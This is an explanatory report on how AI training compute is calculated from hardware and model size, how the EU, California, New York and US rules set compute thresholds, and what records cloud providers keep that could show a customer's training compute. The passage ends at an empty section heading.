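# Training compute, training time and training efficiency: what AI rules count and what cloud providers can see

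## How do chips, time and efficiency add up to training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Lawmakers have begun to use it as a threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has extra duties if training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Developers often rent the computers from cloud providers, companies that offer remote use of their hardware, so regulators have an obvious reason to ask those companies which customers are near the threshold. How well a provider could answer depends on what goes into the total.

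An AI model here means a large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process in which the model learns from a large amount of data by adjusting its parameters. For a language model, the data is text split into small pieces called tokens, each about as long as a short word. A training run is this process from start to finish, and it takes weeks or months for the largest models.

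Nearly all the arithmetic in a training run is multiplication of large grids of numbers. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does this very fast. The example below is the H100, made by the American company NVIDIA. One chip is far from enough for a big model, so developers use a cluster, which is thousands of chips that train the same model together over a fast network.

A data centre for advanced AI houses tens of thousands of accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent this hardware because building a data centre costs so much upfront. Legal texts call this arrangement "infrastructure as a service", or IaaS. The customer runs its own software on the hardware and pays for chips and time. The usual unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip at one customer's disposal for one hour.

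### A quantity and a rate

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, usually adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine does it, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler use the example of the A100, an older NVIDIA chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for one week, or at half that speed for two, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

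Writers use "FLOPS" and "FLOPs" inconsistently. NVIDIA (2022) writes "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second. The research group EleutherAI gives the speed of a whole cluster "in FLOPs", while *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, uses "FLOPs" for a total. A petaflop-day is also a total (8.64 × 10^19 operations), although its name sounds like a speed. Anyone who compares a legal figure with a chip's datasheet first has to check whether each number is a total or a rate per second.

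### Counting from the hardware

Developers in the EU can find two formulas for training compute in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of use

If the number of chips changes during the run, the European Commission has the developer apply the formula to each stretch of time and add up the results.

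Peak speed is the highest rate that the maker states for a chip, and a single chip has several. For 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate by letting the chip skip part of the work when zeros fall in a regular pattern. According to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the sparsity figure matters only for inference, the running of a finished model. The right figure for training is therefore half as high, about 989 trillion FLOP/s, which the European Commission also uses. Peak speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit rate.

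Estimates of training compute can easily be off by a wide margin. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization to reach 10^26 operations, but they don't state the peak speed they assumed. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the same run would reach about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into the operations the model needs. It never reaches 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips across the network, and some work doesn't divide evenly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large distributed runs at around 30–50%.

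No gauge on the chip shows this share. *Model FLOPs utilization*, to use its technical name, comes out of a calculation, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives as

utilization = tokens per second × operations needed per token ÷ peak speed

Both terms in the numerator come from the training job itself. One is how fast it processes text, and the other depends on how the model is built. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again. The chip performs these repeated operations, but they are not "needed" operations, so they don't count towards utilization. The European Commission leaves them out of training compute as well.

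Sources also divide by different peak speeds when they calculate utilization. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* uses the peak for the run's number format, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the 16-bit peak. An 8-bit run on H100s that scores 40% by the benchmark's definition scores 20% by the other. Either definition works if the hardware formula uses the same peak speed, but a utilization figure reported without its peak speed can mislead by a factor of two.

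### Counting from the model

The other formula needs no chips at all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues introduced it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) because they needed a quick way to compare models of very different sizes. The 6 is 2 + 2 + 2.

When a token passes forward through the model, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The software then compares the model's prediction with the real text and works backward through the layers, making two calculations for each layer. The first finds how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which is used to update them. The second finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which is used in the calculations for the layer before it. Each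 calculation is a matrix multiplication about as large as the one in the forward pass, so it takes another two operations per parameter. The total is six operations per parameter for each training token.

(Some measuring software counts a multiplication with its addition as a single operation, because the chip executes them as one instruction. Epoch AI counts two, since chip makers usually do so when they state peak speeds. Mixing the conventions halves or doubles the result.)

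The formula doesn't depend on how fast the chips are or how long the job takes. Speed matters only for working out how long training will take. EleutherAI connects the two in one equation, where the cluster's actual speed times the training time equals 6 × parameters × tokens.

The rule is rough in several situations, including training on long stretches of text. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the same stretch, because it was small for the models they studied. But it grows with the length of the stretch. For the usual model design, How To Scale Your Model gives it as T/(8D) of the rest of the compute, where T is the number of tokens in the stretch and D is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the model. At a width of about 8,000, attention adds an eighth to the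 total for stretches of 8,000 tokens and doubles it for stretches of 64,000.

The error can be much larger for models that use only part of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parallel blocks, called "experts", and sends each token to just a few of them. The formula should count only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, because the others add no arithmetic. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model, with 256 experts and 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Its pretraining, the main round of learning from text, used 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the active parameters, but 7.2 × 10^25 with all of them, which is more than twenty times too many. The European Commission avoids this error by offering the short formula only for some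 large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Its general formula multiplies the number of passes by the operations in one pass.

A count of pretraining tokens leaves out later training. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens, for example, do not include the four weeks of reinforcement learning that Reflection AI ran afterward on about 10,500 newer NVIDIA chips, a total of some 7 million chip-hours. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. The factor of 6 does not apply directly to this stage, because generating text takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter and token. The full six apply only to the tokens the model then learns from.

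### An imaginary run

Suppose a developer plans a dense language model with 500 billion parameters and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens. Before renting anything, it can work out

6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10^25 operations

It then rents 20,000 H100s from a cloud provider and trains using 16-bit numbers. The cluster's peak speed is 20,000 × 989 trillion, or just under 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the developer achieves 40% utilization, the useful speed is 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the run takes about 7.6 million seconds, or 88 days. The provider bills the developer for 42 million chip-hours.

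The developer can use the training log to check its 40% utilization figure during the run. Each token takes 6 × 500 billion = 3 trillion operations, so at 40% utilization the cluster should process about 2.6 million tokens a second. If the log shows 2 million, utilization is closer to 30%, and the run will finish a month late.

| Utilization | Days to finish the planned model | Chip-hours | Operations after 88 days, if the run continues |
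|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 117 | 56 million | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 88 | 42 million | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 70 | 34 million | 7.5 × 10^25 |

The developer knows which model it is building, so it can read the table from left to right, with total compute fixed and utilization determining the training time. Someone who knows only that 20,000 chips were busy for 88 days can use only the last column and doesn't know which row applies.

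The two formulas agree in this example because the 88 days were calculated from the total. Real cases are less neat, even in official documents. One of the European Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, which took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission calculates a total of 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the model formula, that total implies about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest training set anywhere else in the list. That seems unlikely. Either the chips ran well below 50% utilization, or a good part of those hours went into something other than ordinary passes over text. If the model trained on 36 trillion tokens, like two others on the list, the true total was a third of the Commission's figure. This model is far below any threshold that matters, but outsiders who estimate compute from chip-hours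 and a guess at utilization do the same calculation, with the same uncertainty.

### Two things called efficiency

People use "training efficiency" to mean either utilization or algorithmic efficiency, which is how capable a model becomes per operation. Heim and Koessler describe progress in algorithmic efficiency as a gradual fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance as techniques improve.

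In the imaginary run, better engineering that lifts utilization from 40% to 50% saves 18 days. The model and its training compute, 6 × 10^25 operations, stay the same. If the developer instead finds a better training method that produces an equally capable model from 10 trillion tokens, utilization stays at 40%, but training compute falls to 3 × 10^25 operations and the run ends after 44 days. In both cases, the cloud provider sees a customer give the chips back early. But only the better training method lowers the operation count that a rule would use, moving the developer towards the threshold or below it. From here on, "utilization" refers to the first kind of improvement and "algorithmic efficiency" to the second.

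### Who can do which sum

The developer can use the model formula before training starts, because it chooses the number of parameters and tokens itself. The European Commission accepts estimates made before training ends if, in the developer's best judgement, they are accurate to within 30%. For the imaginary model, that would allow any estimate between 4.2 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^25.

The provider cannot use that formula because the code, data and training settings belong to the customer, and as Heim and colleagues point out, providers typically cannot inspect them, by design. The provider can still use the hardware formula, but it knows only two of the four factors: the number of chips it has rented out and their peak speed, which depends on the chip model and the number format. It does not know the utilization, and it does not know how long the run will last until the customer stops. A reservation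 sets a period, but the customer may extend it or spend half of it on something else.

Heim and Koessler list as an advantage of training compute that outside parties, such as compute providers, can verify it. From rental records alone, a provider can verify only an upper limit. Heim and colleagues call this limit the customer's "compute budget", the computing power of the rented cluster times the period of access, which the customer can divide among workloads as it likes. On the day the imaginary run begins, its developer already expects it to take 6 × 10^25 operations, while the provider can calculate that 20,000 H100s, at their 16-bit peak, can do at most 1.7 × 10^24 a day.

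## Which rules use these quantities, and who has to count?

The imaginary model, at 6 × 10^25 operations, is at six times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below California's, which is 10^26. Most AI rules that refer to computing set a threshold on total operations per model. Legislators have also tried thresholds based on the speed of a cluster and the cost of training, which can classify the same run differently. No rule sets a threshold for utilization, although it affects how soon a run reaches a given total and how much the run costs.

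| Rule | What it measures | Line | Who counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations per model | 10^25 | Developer | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Operations per model | 10^26 | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Operations per model | 10^26 | Developer | Signed December 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Operations per model | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Developer | October 2023 to January 2025 |
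| US Executive Order 14110 | Speed of a cluster | 10^20 per second | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Operations and cost | 10^26 and $100 million | Developer | Vetoed in 2024 |

### Total operations per model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". The duties fall on the model's "provider", which in the Act means the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, not the cloud provider. A company that pays someone else to train its model still has to know how many operations the training took.

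The developer must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents (summarized in Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.

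That last clause makes the deadline much earlier. Companies plan large runs and reserve chips in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two-week period begins. If it is under, the developer has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The imaginary cluster's developer would have known before training started that the run would pass 10^25 operations, which would happen on about day 15.

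The notification gives the estimated total to two significant figures and explains how the developer arrived at it. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the Act in 2026, and a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows later deadlines for "high-risk" systems. Constantin reports that the amendment did not change the systemic-risk rules.

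California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release the model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

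Companies that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly give the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a dollar threshold as well. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasts this with SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to be more like California's law. The agreed version has the 10^26 compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

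Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, was the first rule anywhere with a compute threshold. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to report planned training, security measures, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of tests in which people try to make the model do harm. Until the Secretary chose other criteria, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The imaginary cluster would perform 10^23 operations in three and a half hours. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

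### The speed of a cluster

The same order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines stood in a single data centre, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. (The order also called for reports from cloud providers about some foreign customers.)

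Applying this test requires no information about any model. Heim and Koessler point out that it covers possession of hardware, which the owner may use to run finished models instead of training new ones. Utilization does not affect the result, because the test uses the hardware's theoretical maximum speed. The number format does, since reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak but only about 50,500 at their 8-bit peak. The order did not specify a format, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s could fall on either side of the threshold.

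The imaginary cluster of 20,000 chips is below the reporting threshold for clusters in both formats. At 40% utilization, it could still reach 10^26 operations in 146 days, so a developer could cross the order's threshold for models on a cluster that nobody had to report. A cluster exactly at the speed threshold would need 29 days at the same utilization.

### Money

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a test based on both operations and cost. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the test was more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. The cost would have been based on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

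Unlike a compute threshold, a cost threshold depends on utilization. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price, the imaginary run costs about $76 million at 40% utilization and $101 million at 30%. The model and its training compute are the same in both cases, but only the developer with the less efficient software would exceed a $100 million threshold.

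Their own figure for a run of 10^26 operations is $70 million. By the hardware formula, that would require each H100 to do useful work at 72% of its 16-bit peak, far above the usual range for large runs. At 40%, the run would cost about $126 million. So SB 1047 might or might not have covered a model just over the operations threshold, depending on an efficiency assumption that the bill left to the developer.

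SB 53's revenue test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the training run. It limits the heavier duties to companies that can afford them, and anyone with access to a company's accounts can check whether the company meets it.

### What goes into the total

Developers do a lot of computing around a model, and rules with thresholds such as 10^26 operations differ on which parts of it count toward the model's total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. Executive Order 14110 did not specify which computing to count, since its test referred only to the quantity of computing power used to train the model.

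SB 53 is more specific. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training, often for a particular use), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law does not mention synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model or by an earlier version of the same one, so it is arguable whether producing this data is part of "computing for the original training run".

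The EU counts the most. Its general rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the European Commission works through several cases:

- **Synthetic data** counts if the public has no access to it, including the samples that the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.
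- **Merged models** bring their history with them. If a developer averages the parameters of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations, the result stands at 1.2 × 10^25 and is over the line, with almost no new computation.
- **Research and failed experiments** do not count if the only thing they contribute is what people learned from them. Safety tests and other evaluations don't count either.
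- **Helper models** are also exempt. These include reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the larger "parent" in distillation, where a model learns from another model's output.

An abandoned pretraining run seems to fall under the exemption for lessons learned, as long as the developer discards the parameters. If the next run starts from those parameters, the earlier operations count.

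Suppose the imaginary developer also has a model of the same size write 20 trillion tokens of private training text, most of which the developer discards. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^25 operations. The developer uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it had earlier abandoned a run after 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

| Work | Operations (× 10^25) | Pretraining only | SB 53, without synthetic data | EU guidelines |
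|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Writing private synthetic text | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 |
| Abandoned run | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **12.5** | **6.0** | **9.0** | **11.0** |

California's threshold is 10 in these units. The developer exceeds it only if synthetic data counts, and the statute is unclear on whether it does. The model is over the EU's threshold by all three methods. But if every figure were a tenth as large, it would be over 10^25 by the EU's method and under it by the other two.

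Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance are based on pretraining, that fine-tuning adds little compute (usually about 1%, and up to 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model), and that measuring again after every modification would be burdensome. The claim that fine-tuning adds little looks weaker now. Reflection AI's Beam, the model with 256 experts, used about 7 million chip-hours for reinforcement learning, while its pretraining would take about 2.3 million hours on H100s at 40% utilization. Hours on different chips are not directly comparable, and reinforcement learning may use the chips less efficiently, but this much later training is hard to dismiss as a small addition. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much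 as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

Their worry about repeated measurement is easier to address. The European Commission holds a company responsible for a model it modifies only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of the imaginary model's pretraining compute would be 2 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't determine or estimate the original total for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

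The EU has two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model is "general-purpose", it uses a criterion of 10^23 operations combined with the ability to generate language, images or video. For this criterion, the developer of an ordinary model counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the separate 10^25 threshold, the developer counts the cumulative total. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one under both definitions, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit makes the chips faster without changing the total for a given amount of training.

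### Why legislators chose total compute

Legislators want to find dangerous models, and the number of training operations is only a rough guide to danger. According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (the error in its predictions), and lower loss tends to go with greater abilities. Greater abilities make a model more useful for harmful purposes and more widely used, so a failure could do more harm. Each step is a correlation with exceptions, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

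They still prefer training compute as a first filter because it can be estimated while the run is still being planned. Regulators can't test a model's abilities until it exists, or know how many users it has until it is released. The developer also has its own reasons to estimate compute accurately, since it is about to spend tens of millions of dollars on chips. An early estimate leaves time to require, for instance, better protection against theft before the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. A filter based on observed abilities could be too late for such a jump.

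The European Commission also points out that training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in a single number, so a rule can use one threshold instead of two. Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could make a model do worse on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting training compute generally produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same.

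A high threshold also leaves out universities and small companies without anyone having to examine their finances, because ten times the operations cost ten times as much at a given price and utilization. This protection weakens as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, which would cut the cost of a 10^26-operation run by about four fifths in five years.

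A high compute total is a reason to examine a model more closely, not to ban it. Heim and Koessler use it this way, and compare compute thresholds with the EU's rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess their risks. The findings of the closer examination then determine what the company has to do.

### The developer's own count

Nearly all of these rules rely on the developer to count. The EU lets developers choose the method if they document their assumptions. With the 30% margin for error, a developer whose estimate is 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify the Commission, even if the true total is 1.17 × 10^25. If a developer fails to notify when it should have, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer, but it first needs a reason to suspect that the total was higher. It can ask for the model's technical documentation, which the developer also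 writes.

California doesn't collect training compute figures. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires the transparency report to include items such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but not training compute. Developers also have no duty to notify the state when they cross 10^26 operations. A developer that wrongly believes it is below that threshold won't publish a report, and the state will have no compute figure to check.

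The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110 also relied on self-reporting, but an inspector could have checked those reports by counting the chips in a building. The total compute used to train one model is harder to check. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that training compute can be estimated before training and verified afterward, and lists these as separate advantages. But even after training, an outsider working from the hardware doesn't know its utilization.

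SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department has to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, and whether anyone else can verify it.

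## What does a cloud provider record about a customer's job?

A cloud provider keeps records about its customers so that it can bill them and keep its machines running. Heim and colleagues examined whether a regulator could use the same records to check a developer's count. They interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and read public documentation and the privacy policies of six companies, from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud to smaller firms such as Lambda Labs. They sort the information into five layers, which this table simplifies:

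| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? | What it reveals about training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Yes, much of it | Whose chips to add together |
| Billing | Chip model, number of chips, hours | Yes | Hardly | An upper limit |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently | Whether the chips are busy, and which ones work together |
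| Machine | Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Some do | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently | Roughly how hard the chips are working |
| Workload | Code, data, settings | No | Unclear | The total, by way of the model formula |

The interviews are almost three years old, so the provider documentation and research below, mostly from 2025 and 2026, are a useful check on them.

### Names and bills

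Providers know their customers' names, email addresses and bank details, and some hold copies of identity documents. They also log where users connect from and on what device. Customers can fake much of this information. A company with two accounts under different names looks like two smaller customers, which makes its total operations hard to count. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers treat their few largest customers the way banks treat high-risk clients. For such clients, a bank may even commission an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners.

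Billing records are much more reliable. The provider assigns the machines, so a customer can hardly misstate how many it has or for how long. Customers who rent on demand pay by the second or by the hour, and others reserve machines for days or months. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can suggest that machines elsewhere are part of the same training run. For the imaginary developer with 20,000 H100s, the provider would know the chip model, the number of chips and the 42 million chip-hours. However, the provider bills for a chip-hour whether or not the chip does any work.

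Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and puts provider records in the most mature category, "currently deployable". The rating leans heavily on Heim and colleagues' own assessment, so it gives that assessment only limited independent support. Ansari also identifies the main gap in a provider's records, which is that they cover only its own machines and not chips that the customer owns or rents from a competitor.

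### Power, traffic and chip activity

Providers monitor power and network traffic to find broken machines. A working chip draws far more power than an idle one, so the provider can easily tell whether a cluster is busy. Estimating how much work the cluster is doing is harder, because power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations.

Network traffic can reveal a lot about a customer's job. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei's cloud division has used since October 2024 on a platform for training language models. The platform's engineers could see which machines each customer rented, but not how many training jobs the customer was running or which machines belonged to which job. They also had network switch records showing when each transfer started, how long it took, how big it was and which machines it connected.

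LLMPrism first groups the chips that exchange data, because chips in separate jobs have no reason to do so. Transfers inside a single machine never reach a switch, so the system also merges groups that sit on exactly the same set of machines. It then looks for regular bursts of traffic. Training proceeds in steps, and at the end of each step, chips that hold copies of the same part of the model exchange their results, which produces a burst. The time from one burst to the next is the length of a step.

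LLMPrism found 19 separate training jobs in one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 chips, and the customers confirmed the result. On a test job with 1,024 chips, its timeline of the training steps was within 0.3% of the job's own logs. These results come from the company's internal customers, because outside customers' settings were private and the answers could not be checked against them. None of the tests involved a customer trying to hide a job.

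A provider can't calculate the number of operations from a timeline of training steps alone. In the imaginary run, the cluster would process about 26 million tokens in a ten-second step at 40% utilization and about 20 million at 30%, but the timeline would be the same in both cases.

To count a job's operations more directly, a provider would need readings from inside the machines. AI chips contain performance counters, circuits that count events such as executed instructions. Heim and colleagues say that counters that separate operations by number format would measure a job's operations directly. But they call this degree of monitoring "unusual" for an individual customer, and say that a provider would have to state clearly in its terms of service how it collects and uses the data.

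Simpler readings show how active a chip's cores (its many small processing units) and memory are. It isn't entirely clear how common these readings are, because the paper's main table lists them as "potentially" collected already, while an appendix table lists them as collected. The main table also notes that some providers collect them, which is probably the safest interpretation. Core activity differs from utilization because a core can be active while working well below its peak speed.

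A customer who wants to mislead the provider at the cluster or machine level has to change how the job runs, for example by deliberately leaving chips or memory underused. Heim and colleagues think the lost efficiency might make many such changes too expensive for a run that already costs tens of millions of dollars, but they don't estimate the loss.

### Why code and data stay closed

A provider that could read the developer's settings in the workload layer could calculate training compute with the model formula. Providers do not collect this information, partly because they have promised not to. AWS, for example, promises in its customer agreement not to access or use customers' content except as needed to run its services or comply with the law.

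A contract with exceptions can allow access under a court order, but AWS has also built technical barriers to access. AWS says nobody can log in to a host on Nitro, the platform that runs its rented machines, or read the memory of a customer's machine. It says even the most senior maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands, which the system logs. AWS says several of its other core services have the same "zero operator access" design. If this is accurate, staff cannot look up the size of a customer's model while it trains. But the customer has to trust AWS's account, since AWS designed and runs the system.

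Confidential computing is meant to make that trust unnecessary. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how it works on NVIDIA's chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is the next one.) The customer's job runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the provider's own software cannot read or alter. The main processor encrypts the job's memory, and everything that passes between that processor and the AI chip is also encrypted. Before sending sensitive data, the customer can verify that the hardware is genuine and runs approved firmware, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

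Confidential mode hides more than the workload layer. Performance counters could reveal something about the job, so NVIDIA's chips switch them off in full confidential mode. The chips also restrict the management controller, a separate computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely. Normally the controller can read a chip's temperature and performance counters, among other things, but in confidential mode it can read only whether the card is healthy. A customer can therefore remove the provider's most direct measure of operations by turning on a security feature, and may have good reasons for doing so. The provider would still have the billing records and could measure power and traffic with its own equipment outside the machines.

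It is uncertain how many developers will train large models in confidential mode. On Hopper chips, the mode covers either a single chip or all eight in a server, but it does not encrypt traffic among the eight. Blackwell chips encrypt that traffic, but the mode still covers at most eight chips. The imaginary run would need 2,500 of these eight-chip groups, and the developer would also have to protect the traffic between them.

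Confidential mode seems to cause only a modest loss of speed, at least when running finished models. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that it reduced output by between 1% and 7.5% in tests on a model with 397 billion parameters. Output fell by more than 2% in 12 of the 14 tests, although the article advertises 98% of normal performance. If training slowed by the same percentage, an 88-day run would take one to seven days longer. But NVIDIA did not test training on thousands of machines, which involves much more communication.

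Heim and colleagues suggest that trusted execution environments might one day also help with oversight, by letting a customer prove a single fact, such as how much compute a job used, without showing the provider anything else. In 2024 they did not consider these techniques ready for production use.

### Bare machines, virtual machines and managed services

The type of service a provider sells also affects how much it can see. A customer who rents a "bare metal" server gets the physical machine and controls all the software on it, while the provider keeps control of the network. Heim and colleagues rate core activity and performance counters as difficult to collect in this arrangement. The provider might be able to collect this data through the management controller instead, if it keeps control of that controller and the customer has not turned on confidential mode.

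A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but runs on provider software called a hypervisor. Heim and colleagues list the hypervisor as one place where a provider could take measurements. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) argues that virtualization hides low-level readings and prevents anyone from attributing compute use to a particular customer or job.

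The disagreement may result from how the provider connects the AI chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe "pass-through", in which a virtual machine gets whole chips to itself and only the driver inside that virtual machine can access them. A driver is the software an operating system uses to control a device. The hypervisor can still measure the virtual machine's other activity, but it has no driver of its own to read the chips.

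AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* explains how customers can collect chip readings from a rented virtual machine. The machine needs NVIDIA's driver and a small monitoring program, and the customer must list the readings it wants in a configuration file. Without this setup, no chip readings appear in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. The instructions cover only what customers can set up, so AWS may well log other things for its own purposes. Heim and colleagues found that no major provider publishes exactly how it measures usage for billing.

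With a managed service, the provider runs more of the software. *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026) announced readings of chip activity, memory and temperature for machines that AWS manages for the customer, who only has to turn on a monitoring option. The provider can record more on a managed training platform, because it also supplies the training software and starts the jobs. *L4* (2025) describes a platform much like Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI, and a tool that diagnoses failed training jobs there by analysing their logs. Training logs often include the speed in tokens per second, one of the two numbers the provider otherwise lacks for calculating utilization.

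Even on a managed platform, the provider may not be allowed to see the settings of a customer's job. Jiang and colleagues also studied a managed training platform, whose engineers did not know these settings because customers wanted to keep them private. The study needed the network records for this reason.

The largest training runs are probably towards the less visible end of this range. Heim and colleagues expect them to run on machines reserved for a single customer, as bare metal or with a hypervisor. The developers behind these runs also have the most to lose if someone copies their methods, and they have the staff to manage their own training software.

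### Two ways to estimate the compute

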